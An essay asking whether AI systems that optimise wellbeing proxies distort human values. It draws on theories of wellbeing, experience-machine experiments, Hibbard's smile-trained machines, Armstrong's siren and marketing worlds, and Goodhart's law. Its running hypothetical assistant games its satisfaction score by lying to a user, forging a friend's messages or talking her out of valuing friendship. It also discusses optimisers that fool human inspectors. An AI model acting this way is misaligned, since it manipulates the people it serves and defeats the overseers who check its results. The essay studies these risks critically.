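# Preference shaping by AI systems and whether optimising wellbeing distorts human values

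## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

Preference shaping is any effect that a technical system has on what people want or value, whether or not its designers intended it. Advertisers, teachers and friends shape preferences too. The subject becomes harder when a system's purpose is to make people better off, because how well a person thinks her life is going depends partly on what she wants from it. A system built to raise her wellbeing might improve her life, or it might lead her to want less or to want different things.

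Suppose a developer scores an AI assistant only by how satisfied its user says she is with her life at the end of each week, from 0 to 10. She has quarrelled with an old friend, and her rating has dropped from 8 to 6. The assistant could help her work out what went wrong, write to the friend and arrange to meet. That would take weeks, depend on someone the assistant has no contact with, and might fail. The assistant could instead suggest, over many conversations, that adult friendships matter less than people suppose and that her work is enough. If either approach succeeds, her rating returns to 8, and the developer can't tell from the score whether she has repaired the friendship or stopped missing it.

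Some people do want to build something like this imaginary assistant. *Positive AI*, a paper by the design researchers van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), proposes wellbeing as the single overarching aim of AI systems. It notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI. One obstacle it lists is that wellbeing changes slowly, while engineers optimise systems in fast cycles. A developer in a hurry would have good reason to settle for something like a weekly report.

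### Terms

A preference is a person's ranking of options at a given time, and it may be shallow or passing, like wanting tea rather than coffee this morning. A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters and revises their preferences. Someone who values loyalty, for example, may come to prefer a difficult phone call to a pleasant evening. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking alone leaves out much of what those values mean. A system that shifts a preference may change only one choice, but a system that shifts a value changes how the person will form many later preferences.

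People also have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) give the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. They use a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for people's views about how their preferences form. For example, someone might be glad to lose her taste for gambling but still object to losing it through subliminal messages. "Meta-preference" is a convenient word for both kinds of preference.

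Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The words "for the person" distinguish it from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good, but not good for the painting.

Wellbeing can't be measured directly, so anyone who wants to use a machine to raise it needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on a given objective. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes reinforcement learning systems as very powerful optimisers. These systems learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. He warns that even when a proxy is almost right, the result of maximising it can be disastrous when judged by the true goal. In his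 small-scale example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

### What wellbeing is, and what the measures record

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

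According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so only things that affect a person's experience can make her better or worse off.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. What she wants has to actually happen, so someone who wants not to be deceived is worse off when others deceive her, even if she never finds out.

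According to objective list theories, things such as knowledge, friendship and the development of her abilities are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Other things, such as being manipulated or betrayed, are bad for her whether or not she wants to avoid them.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) discusses these three alongside a smaller literature, which holds that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life. Someone who accepts that view will treat the weekly report as almost a direct measure of wellbeing, and will worry less about the case of the two friends. The three larger families disagree about how valuable engineered happiness would be.

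Common measures of wellbeing record something narrower than any list of goods. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries whose guidelines many statistical offices follow, treats subjective wellbeing as one component of wellbeing, alongside income, health, knowledge, safety and social connections. It divides subjective wellbeing into affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia. Affect is what a person feels at a given time, and surveys capture it best when the questions cover a short period such as the past day. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of her life or some part of it. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD uses eudaimonia to mean the feeling that one is living well. Questions about it cover whether people find what they do worthwhile and meaningful, and whether they feel competent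 and autonomous. Scales of meaning in life belong here and also record a perception, so a person can score highly on one while spending her days on something that an objective list theorist would call worthless.

Technology companies more often rely on behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and hours spent. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. According to Franklin and colleagues, recommender systems have largely dropped user ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many papers on recommendation also assume that the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

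A person's standards affect all of these readings, most obviously life evaluation. In the Cantril ladder, a widely used question, people imagine a ladder with "the best possible life for you" at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they stand on. What counts as the best possible life depends on what the respondent can imagine and thinks worth having. Ratings of meaning depend on what she considers worthwhile, and her clicks depend on her present tastes, including any she acquired from using the platform. Momentary feeling depends least on standards, but a person still feels disappointed only when something falls short of what she expected.

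### Beliefs, preferences and readings

There are three ways to raise a satisfaction report without improving the life behind it, and people who discuss the subject often run them together. One line of notation keeps them apart:

*r* = *R*(*S*(*b*, *v*))

Here *b* is what the person believes about her circumstances, *v* is the set of standards she judges them by, *S* is how satisfied she is as a result, *R* is how she turns that satisfaction into a number, and *r* is that number. An honest improvement raises *S* by changing *b*, as when the friend comes back and she knows it.

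The assistant might instead tell her, falsely, that the friend has forgiven her and is just busy. This changes a belief. She still values friendship as much as before, and learning the truth would lower her report again. If the assistant persuades her that friendship matters little, it changes *v*, and news about the friend will no longer lower her report because she no longer minds. Or the assistant might show her accounts of a famine just before she fills in the form, so that the life she called a 6 last week now looks like an 8. This changes how she uses the scale, though she misses her friend as much as before.

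Changes in factual belief and changes in standards are hard to separate in practice. Someone who comes to believe that most adult friendships fade, for example, may gradually care less about keeping hers. How we judge such a change will depend a good deal on whether the belief that started it was true.

Survey researchers face the same difficulty on a national scale. Average reported life satisfaction in many rich countries has stayed flat over decades of economic growth, a pattern called the Easterlin paradox. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, give two explanations. People's aspirations may rise with their incomes, making them harder to satisfy. Or people may become more satisfied but also rate their lives more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has improved. In the notation, either *v* or *R* has changed. Both explanations fit the same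 data, and Prati and Senik report that no study has yet definitively separated them.

The effect can be large. Average reported satisfaction in Ukraine, they note, was the same in 2023, after the Russian invasion, as in 2018. A migration lottery gives a cleaner comparison. New Zealand admits some Tongan applicants by lot, and Stillman and colleagues surveyed winners and losers two to five years later, asking both groups to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the rich. The migrants typically had much higher real incomes, yet they placed themselves no higher than the applicants who had lost. But when the researchers asked where they had stood while still in Tonga, the migrants put their old lives about three-quarters of a step lower. They thought they had risen, but comparing their present ratings with those of the people who stayed did not show this.

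Prati and Senik use retrospective ratings of this sort to correct the historical record, and in the corrected record American wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The result depends on the assumption that the scale moved, which they adopt to see what follows from it. The method would offer limited help to an assistant's developer. A user whose values have changed will also judge her past by the new values, so asking her to compare this year with last would not show whether her standards or her grading shifted.

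### The argument in numbered premises

1. Outside influences can change a person's values.
2. The system's score is a reading taken from the person, such as a report of satisfaction.
3. That reading depends on her standards as well as on her circumstances.
4. Changing her standards is sometimes cheaper than improving her circumstances.
5. A strong optimiser finds the cheaper route.

So a system of this kind will sometimes change people's values.

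6. Satisfaction under the changed values can be worse for her than what she lost.

So a world can seem desirable to the people in it and still be worse for them.

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument. It starts from the claims that human values are malleable, that some changes of value are problematic and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. It warns that these systems may cause illegitimate changes and may also prevent legitimate ones. This argument does not depend on a score or an optimiser, so it also covers side effects, meaning changes that a system causes even though they do nothing for its objective. The numbered argument is narrower, but it gives a reason to expect steady pressure towards whatever values are easiest to satisfy.

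The claim that values can change has the most everyday support. Children do not hold the politics and loyalties they will have at fifty. Similar beginnings can also lead to different values, which counts against the idea that adult values were there all along. A child who hates all violence may grow up a pacifist, or may conclude that only a strong state keeps violence down, depending on what she reads and whom she meets. Schooling is partly a deliberate attempt to influence such outcomes. Parenthood, or immersion in an unfamiliar culture, can change what adults care about in ways they could not have foreseen. Some people take up poetry before they can enjoy it, hoping to become someone who does. And because nobody begins life with a view on everything, people keep meeting situations in which they must evaluate things they have never had to evaluate before.

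Smaller choices also affect preferences. Franklin and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychological research, say that people act on what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. If so, a system that only steers what a person does, without trying to persuade her of anything, may still change her tastes.

A sceptic can grant all this and hold that only shallow values change. On this view, someone who learns to love poetry has found a new source of pleasure, and she already valued pleasure. But one can posit a fixed higher value behind any change, so the view is compatible with every possible history and doesn't explain how a person's values developed. Even if the sceptic is right, the objection would not defeat the numbered argument, which requires only that an assistant could alter how much friendship counts in a person's judgement of her life. The everyday evidence leaves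 open how much power any particular AI system has, since families and schools work on people for years with mixed success.

The score comes from the person by design, and the survey evidence supports the claim that it depends on her standards. Whether it is easier to change her standards or her circumstances is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case. Helping someone to accept a chronic illness may be easier than curing it, and also good for her. Persuading a hungry person that she doesn't mind hunger would be harder than feeding her. In the case of the quarrel, the assistant can reach the user every evening and the friend not at all, which favours persuasion. Whether an optimiser then takes the easier route depends on how widely it searches and on whether its score includes effects that appear weeks later. Formal models make these conditions exact.

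The last premise is philosophical. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the daily injection is pleasant or painful. Going without would become very painful, but you will never run short. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength, the first injection would make you better off, because you would then satisfy a strong desire every day. Parfit finds that conclusion implausible, as most readers will.

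Parfit's addict goes on regretting the addiction, which is evidence that something went wrong, but a person whom an assistant has talked out of valuing friendship may regret nothing. Parfit also imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would not regret either choice. If the absence of regret proved a choice better, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. The user's contentment a year later therefore cannot by itself show that she is better off without her friend. Parfit's remedy is to consider the preferences she would have had in each alternative and to favour the one in which the strongest are fulfilled. But a system that can change what a person wants may also be able to change how strongly she wants it.

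## What engineered happiness is worth on each theory of wellbeing

The last numbered premise was that satisfaction under changed values can be worse for a person than what she lost. Whether this is true depends on what wellbeing is, and three variations on the quarrel between friends show how the answer differs between theories.

### Three cases

In the deception case, the assistant tells the woman her friend has forgiven her, and from then on it writes the friend's messages itself. She believes the friendship has resumed. In the altered-tastes case, the assistant tells her nothing false, but over many evenings it talks her out of caring about friendship. She knows her friend has gone and doesn't mind. In the altered-mood case, she knows her friend has gone and still wants her back, but an implant keeps her cheerful. In the earlier notation, deception changes *b*, altering her tastes changes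 *v*, and the implant raises *S* without changing *b* or *v*.

We assume throughout that her happiness is real and not just reported, that it lasts for the rest of her life, and that she never learns that anyone engineered it. The table shows whether, on each theory, she is worse off than if the friend had really come back and she were exactly as happy. We keep her happiness equal in the two lives because, on almost every theory, a difference would favour the happier life, and the comparison would tell us little.

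| Theory | Deception | Altered tastes | Altered mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | No | No |
| Simple desire theory | Yes, because she wants the real friend | No, because she no longer wants the friend | Yes, because she still wants the friend |
| Informed-desire theory | Yes | Only if knowing more would revive the old desire | Yes, unless knowing more would end the desire |
| Objective list theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
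| Sumner's authentic happiness | Yes, if she would mind on learning the truth | Yes, because her new standards are not her own | Yes, unless she would endorse her life knowing about the implant |

For a hedonist, engineered happiness is worth as much as an equal amount of any other happiness. Facts about a person's life can still matter, but only through the pleasure they bring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of winning a Nobel Prize, which a hedonist can agree makes a life go better for that reason.

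On simple desire theory, the deceived woman is worse off because she wants her friend's forgiveness and has received only convincing messages. The woman with the implant feels fine, but her desire is also unfulfilled. When the assistant has removed the woman's desire for friendship, though, she no longer has a desire that could go unfulfilled. A desire theorist could insist that her old desire still counts, but then a contented dentist would be worse off for not fulfilling a childhood wish to drive trains. The woman might also have a meta-preference against anyone reshaping her tastes, and she would be worse off in that respect if she kept it, but a thorough assistant would talk her out of that preference too.

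Informed-desire theorists count the desires the woman would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. This excludes desires that rest on mistakes, such as wanting to drink from a glass she doesn't know is poisoned. It deals less well with altered tastes. If she stopped caring about her friend because she wrongly came to believe that most adult friendships fade, learning the truth might bring the desire back. But if the assistant changed what she cares about directly, she could know every fact and still not miss her friend. Some informed-desire theorists would have her vividly imagine both lives before choosing. But she might choose differently now than she would have before the change, and the theorist then needs a reason to favour one choice over the other.

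On an objective list theory, she lacks the good of friendship in all three cases. Deception does her further harm because she also lacks knowledge of something central to her life. If the list includes autonomy, the change of tastes does her further harm too, because it reduces her autonomy. Pleasure is usually on the list as well, so an implant could leave her better off than grief would, and a list theorist might recommend one if the friend had died. The theory's drawback is that its supporters must tell a contented woman that her life lacks something she doesn't want.

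In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner tries to respect a person's own view of her life without accepting it uncritically. He holds that welfare is authentic happiness, the happiness of someone who is informed and autonomous. Happiness here includes being satisfied with her life by her own standards as well as feeling good.

Her satisfaction meets the information condition only if it would last if she learned the truth. Sumner leaves it to her to decide how much the truth matters. A woman who discovers that her partner deceived her for years may decide that those years were worthless, or that they were good all the same, and he thinks nobody else has the standing to overrule her. Altered tastes can pass this test, since she already knows that the friend has gone. But they fail the autonomy condition, which requires that she judge her life by her own standards, not ones produced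 by manipulation or conditioning. The implant is harder to classify. Cheerfulness alone is not satisfaction with a life, and if it leads her to judge her life good, that judgement counts only if she would stand by it after learning its cause. Someone who knowingly chose the implant might well stand by it.

### Nozick's experience machine

Most philosophers who reject hedonism have relied on a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. Neuropsychologists stimulate the user's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is actually floating in a tank. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While inside, she believes that everything is really happening.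 Others can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

Nozick suggests three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty, because she is no longer any particular sort of person. Third, the machine confines us to a reality made by people, cut off from anything deeper.

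Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, suggests that the passage, only four paragraphs long, may work as a Rorschach test in which different readers find different arguments. As an argument about wellbeing, it needs four premises:

1. If only experiences made a life go well, life in the machine would be at least as good for a person as life outside.
2. People who consider the offer would refuse it, even leaving aside their duties to others.
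3. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that something besides experience is good for them.

So wellbeing does not consist only of experiences.

In 1974 Nozick argued for the second and third premises and concluded that something matters to us besides experience. That is a claim about what people care about. The fourth premise turns it into a claim about wellbeing, but that step can't be strictly proved. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that people who don't are mistaken.

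Nozick went further when he returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), writing that a connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He also gave an example without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfaction in which the critics who praise his work secretly mock him, his apparently faithful partner has affairs and his children detest him, even if he never finds out. The man takes pleasure in the praise, fidelity and love because he believes they are real, and he wants them to be real.

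The experience machine and the deceived man are both examples of deception. Nozick's remarks also cover altered mood, because he says we want our important emotions to fit the facts, and the woman with the implant is cheerful about a life that still lacks what she wants. His argument mostly doesn't cover altered tastes. The woman whose tastes were altered is in full contact with reality, and her calm fits her circumstances as she now judges them. Nozick's closest example is a "transformation machine", which turns its users into whatever sort of people they would like to be. He thinks nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, and he objects that all such devices live our lives for us. This objection applies more strongly to the assistant, because users of the transformation machine at least choose what they become.

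### Experiments on the machine

For decades philosophers treated Nozick's argument as close to decisive. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, listed twenty-eight scholars who thought it refuted hedonism or any theory on which only mental states matter. He gave the 1974 version to 79 students, and only 16% would plug in. But about a third of those who refused worried about things the scenario rules out, such as a malfunction. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, and 9% said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

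De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, students imagined learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine by mistake, then said whether they wanted to be unplugged. 54% chose to unplug when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

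De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way. People want to stay where they are, whether inside the machine or outside it. He concludes that the reluctance of Nozick's readers to enter the machine is not evidence that they value contact with reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible cause of this reluctance, and points to users of virtual environments such as Second Life who find meaning there.

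These results support only a weaker conclusion. Each group had only 24 students, so one changed answer would move a result by about four percentage points. The 13% figure, the only one the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, comes from the group facing prison, and wanting to avoid prison isn't really a bias. If inertia explained everything, most of the students who were told nothing about their real lives would have chosen to stay, but slightly more than half wanted to leave.

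Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 82 people which would be best for Boris, ignoring effects on anyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine.

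The majority who chose the machine for Boris was about 40 points larger than the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer. Weijers also tested scenarios in between, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 12 points of the difference to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing irrelevant details. On these figures, status quo bias is real but explains less than a third of the difference.

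Some of what looks like inertia may also be attachment to particular people. Leaving a machine after a whole life in it would mean losing everyone you know. Weijers tested this on American adults recruited online. He asked 140 of them to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but no real ones, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and acceptance rose to 68%. So reality seems to matter to people partly because the people they love are in it. Wanting to stay with them is a legitimate reason for a choice, and that wish is close to what the woman loses in all three cases.

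Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the Boris scenario doesn't test hedonism. Life in the machine is much more enjoyable for Boris, so people who value both pleasure and reality could choose it because they value pleasure more. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy and would start a new life whichever he chose, which leaves no status quo to favour. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

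Rowland didn't offer the answer a hedonist should give, that the lives are equally good, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy this mistake is severe enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that people who thought so should have split evenly between the boxes. That seems a fair answer to the objection about the missing option, but comparing otherwise equal lives creates another difficulty, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the "freebie problem" in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. When one life has everything the other has plus contact with reality, with no downside, even someone who is nearly sure that reality is worthless should choose it, just in case. So the result of 73 out of 81 shows that people think reality might be worth something, but it is little evidence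 of how much.

A pill comes closer to the case of altered mood, because it leaves a person's perception of the world alone. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) found that 29% would accept a machine and 53% an experience pill. But in a 2021 study at a Chinese university, K. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that delivers constant pleasure like a heroin high. Only 5.3% thought it a good future to aim for. The question was about a whole world, so respondents may have been judging whether that world was right more than whether it was good for each person in it.

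The experiments show that Nozick's argument lacks the near-unanimous support it seemed to have. They don't show that hedonism is true, and Weijers claims only that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. The studies bear on deception and mood, but none of them changed what the person wanted, so they don't settle the case of altered tastes.

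### The hedonist reply

A hedonist can accept every percentage above, because choices show what people want, and people want many things besides their own good. They keep promises to the dead, and they care about forests they will never visit. If the deceived woman's life strikes us as worse, the hedonist will agree that it rests on a lie and that we wouldn't admire it or want to imitate it. But a life can be less admirable, less interesting or less useful to others without being worse for the person who lives it. By assumption, her happiness is as deep and lasting as it would have been with the real friend. Anyone who insists that the deception harms her must explain how it does so when it makes no difference to her at any moment of her life.

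The hedonist can also explain why engineered happiness seems worth less than the same happiness in a real life. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer discuss comparisons between real and illusory lives that feel identical. The real life usually does some good to other people and the illusory one does none, so moral approval may influence what should be a judgement about welfare. Matthew Silverstein argues in a 2000 paper that pleasure governs how people form their desires, so even a desire for reality exists because of pleasure. His explanation is weaker because it assumes that pleasure always motivates people, and their refusal to enter the experience machine looks like evidence against that.

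In the comments on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a commenter who signs as Toby offers a defence of hedonism that does more than explain away intuitions. Toby argues that almost everything we want for ourselves makes us happy, and that when we ask whether we would still want it without the happiness, we usually find that we wouldn't. Where we think we would, we may have failed to imagine the happiness gone. Toby also argues that something that never affects a person's mental states, such as what someone else does behind closed doors, can't make her life go better. Toby adds that preference-based theories must exclude so many inappropriate preferences, such as those based on false beliefs, that they end up back at hedonism.

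The argument depends mostly on the claim about closed doors, which comes very near to assuming what hedonists need to prove. Nozick warned in 1989 that a reader who at first recoils from the machine, then decides it must be all right because only experiences could matter, has applied hedonism to the example without testing the theory. Hedonism's opponents face a similar difficulty, because the story of the deceived man may not persuade someone who doesn't already think that unfelt facts can harm a person.

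### Yudkowsky's argument, and what the two sides disagree about

Yudkowsky's post begins with a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible and that he would never take them. Stock answered that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said that this was why he would make sure never to take them.

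He argues that every value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the only result that counts. Happiness could result from most of what we do, and even be the most important result, without meeting that condition. When he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, the relief is one effect of his action but not his only reason for acting. Similarly, he can value discovery both for the joy it brings and for itself.

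He thinks full value requires both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He doesn't conclude that facts have value without people, since a screensaver making beautiful pictures that nobody ever sees seems worthless to him. He also cares how people came to be happy, and would think less of a future they reached through someone's manipulation, even if they never knew about it. This objection to manipulation covers altered tastes, which the requirement of contact with reality did not.

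Toby replies that all this can be true and hedonism can be true as well. You might fight to avoid the pill, but your life might still go better if someone slipped it into your drink. Yudkowsky is describing what he aims at when he decides "where to steer the future". Hedonism about wellbeing is a claim about what is good for each person. It doesn't imply that people pursue only their own good, or even that they should think about it much. Toby believes that they end up happier when they don't.

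So Yudkowsky and Toby are mostly answering different questions. Yudkowsky has good evidence that people care about more than happiness, but to conclude that the pill would be bad for them, he must also assume that what people care about helps determine how well their lives go. Desire theorists accept that assumption, Sumner accepts a version of it, and hedonists reject it. Toby has not shown that anyone should build a system to maximise only wellbeing. If hedonism is true, a woman whose assistant talked her out of friendship may be no worse off, but she has still lost something she cared about and would have fought to keep. That loss is an objection to the assistant, but a different one from premise 6, that the change is worse *for her*.

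Yudkowsky's argument also depends on whose values we use. He judges the pill by his present values, but the woman whose tastes have changed would judge her past by her own present values and see nothing to regret. To prefer his judgement to hers, we need a reason to think that some values can be better founded than others. Sumner's autonomy condition is meant to provide one.

### Where seeming well off and being well off come apart

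A weekly satisfaction score can be wrong in different places, and what a developer would have to check depends on the theory.

A simple desire theorist needs facts about the world as well as the woman, so someone would have to contact the friend to discover the deception. Once the assistant has altered the woman's tastes, however, her reported satisfaction is accurate on the simple theory, which makes the theory a poor guard against a system that shapes preferences. An informed-desire theorist must work out what she would want if she knew more, which no survey can observe directly. The error can be largest for an objective list theorist, because she can be content while lacking nearly everything on the list except pleasure. To detect it, the developer would need a defensible list and would have to look at how she lives. On Sumner's theory, the history of her preferences matters too. Two women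 might live alone, know the same facts and report the same satisfaction, but if one gave up on friendship after years of her own reflection and an assistant talked the other out of it, only the first is doing as well as she says.

For a hedonist, most of these errors disappear, but two remain. The score may not match how a person feels, as in the famine example, or it may be accurate this week but predict the rest of her life poorly. A woman who stops caring about friends at forty may be content for ten years and then, at seventy, have nobody to visit her in hospital. Premise 6 can therefore still be true for a hedonist, but only when the new values bring a person less happiness over her lifetime than the old ones would have. Better questions and longer follow-up could in principle detect that.

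## Worlds chosen because they look good

Better questions and longer follow-up make a satisfaction score more accurate as long as nothing is working to influence the answers. But if the questions get harder, an optimiser searches for whatever scores best on them. People who wanted to build machines that make us happy faced this problem long before today's chatbots.

### Machines trained on smiles

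Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist, proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* that we build machines that love people. Engineers would first make simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as innate emotions, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

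In a 2003 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy such a measure with a drug he called "euphoride", or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the AI fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that this scenario required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

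In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) made two replies. The first was that examples don't settle which concept a machine learns. If its teachers label pictures of smiling people as good, and pictures of frowns, cats and boats as bad, the labels fit both "smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile". The second was that even a perfect smile detector wouldn't help. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles.

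The second reply is stronger. Hibbard was right that a capable machine could tell a smiley from a face, but that ability gives it no reason to prefer the one its designers had in mind. Yudkowsky sketches in *Happiness maximizer* how such proposals tend to retreat from smiles to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness". Each step brings the target closer to wellbeing but makes it harder for a machine to measure.

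Hibbard gave up his proposal for a different reason. By 2008 he had replaced smiles with long-term life satisfaction as the AI's goal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that an AI with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this admission made the argument about smiley faces moot.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, extended the worry from smiles to every test that people could apply. He asks readers to imagine a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but tightly controlled. It can only design possible future worlds and show them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve a world, the plan creates exactly that world. The AI must carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

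The people judge each world by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria. These include their values, the ways they would look around, the statistics they would ask for, and any clever schemes for finding out what is really happening. However thorough the criteria are, they are far simpler than a universe, so the AI can design a world that meets all of them while hiding as much suffering as possible where nobody will look. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

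He then removes the AI from the story. Any possible siren world is already a candidate in a search through all possible worlds, even if no one designed it. An unconstrained search for the world that best meets the criteria would eventually come across siren worlds, which would fool the inspectors.

One objection is that good worlds might outnumber siren worlds among the top scorers, because it is easier to make a world happy than to make a miserable one look happy. A siren world has to contain both the misery and everything that conceals it. Armstrong allows for this and answers with the marketing world, which needn't hide anything.

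A marketing world ranks above a good world because all the effort in it goes into impressing the inspector, while the effort in a good world goes into making it good, and its people don't keep announcing that they are happy in case someone is watching. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a scale they both know. One looks after happy people and leaves them free. The other controls human-looking puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. He expects the superintelligence with the puppets to win.

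A siren world is terrible by definition, while a marketing world may be terrible, mediocre or even good, because the search does not measure how good a world actually is. Siren worlds are most worrying when someone hostile designs them, but a marketing world requires only an imperfect test and a very wide search.

Extra tests don't remove the problem. If people filter worlds with a summary statistic, then run automated checks, then visit in person, the search will find worlds that score well on the statistic, pass the checks and impress the visitor.

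A reader of the post asked how anyone could search through possible universes, since nobody has the computing power to simulate even one. Armstrong replied that people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its plan, glance at the result, and approve or reject it. An AI that chose its plans to win approval would be in the position of the designer in the first story, even though the search wouldn't be exhaustive.

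### Where this meets preference shaping

Preference shaping changes a person's standards, *v* in the earlier notation, but neither kind of world has to change anyone's values. A siren world works by changing *b*, the inspector's beliefs. She still wants what she always wanted, but she is wrong about what she is getting. She may also never live in that world, unlike the user of an experience machine, who is deceived about her own life.

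But Armstrong's example of a siren world does change the inspector's standards. At first the world looks complicated, wrong and frightening, with a hint of something more. As she studies it, she feels that she understands it better, and then that she better understands goodness itself. The world confirms ideas about a worthwhile life that she had never managed to put into words, prompts philosophical insights that seem to be her own, and resolves each doubt as it arises. By the time she approves, she is judging the world partly by standards she picked up from looking at it. Someone who visited a society that really was wiser than her own might have the same experience, so the inspector can't tell from the feeling of insight which kind of world she is looking at.

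The two problems also occur together when the people who judge a world are the people who live in it. Suppose a search ranks worlds by how satisfied their inhabitants say they are. Two worlds have equally good health, housing and friendships, but in one of them parents bring up their children to expect very little. That world gets higher ratings, so the search picks it. This is close to the error that Hibbard admitted, except that the search selects a world whose people are already easy to please, so no machine has to modify anyone.

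### Goodhart's law

Armstrong describes the marketing world as a version of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the law's best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen.

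Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. Picking the top scorers then partly means picking those whose scores were raised by error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This form seems the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can discount the score accordingly.

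In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which it was correlated with the goal. Someone who rates her life an 8 is usually doing better than someone who rates it a 6, but a person who reports a 10 every week for years may be manic.

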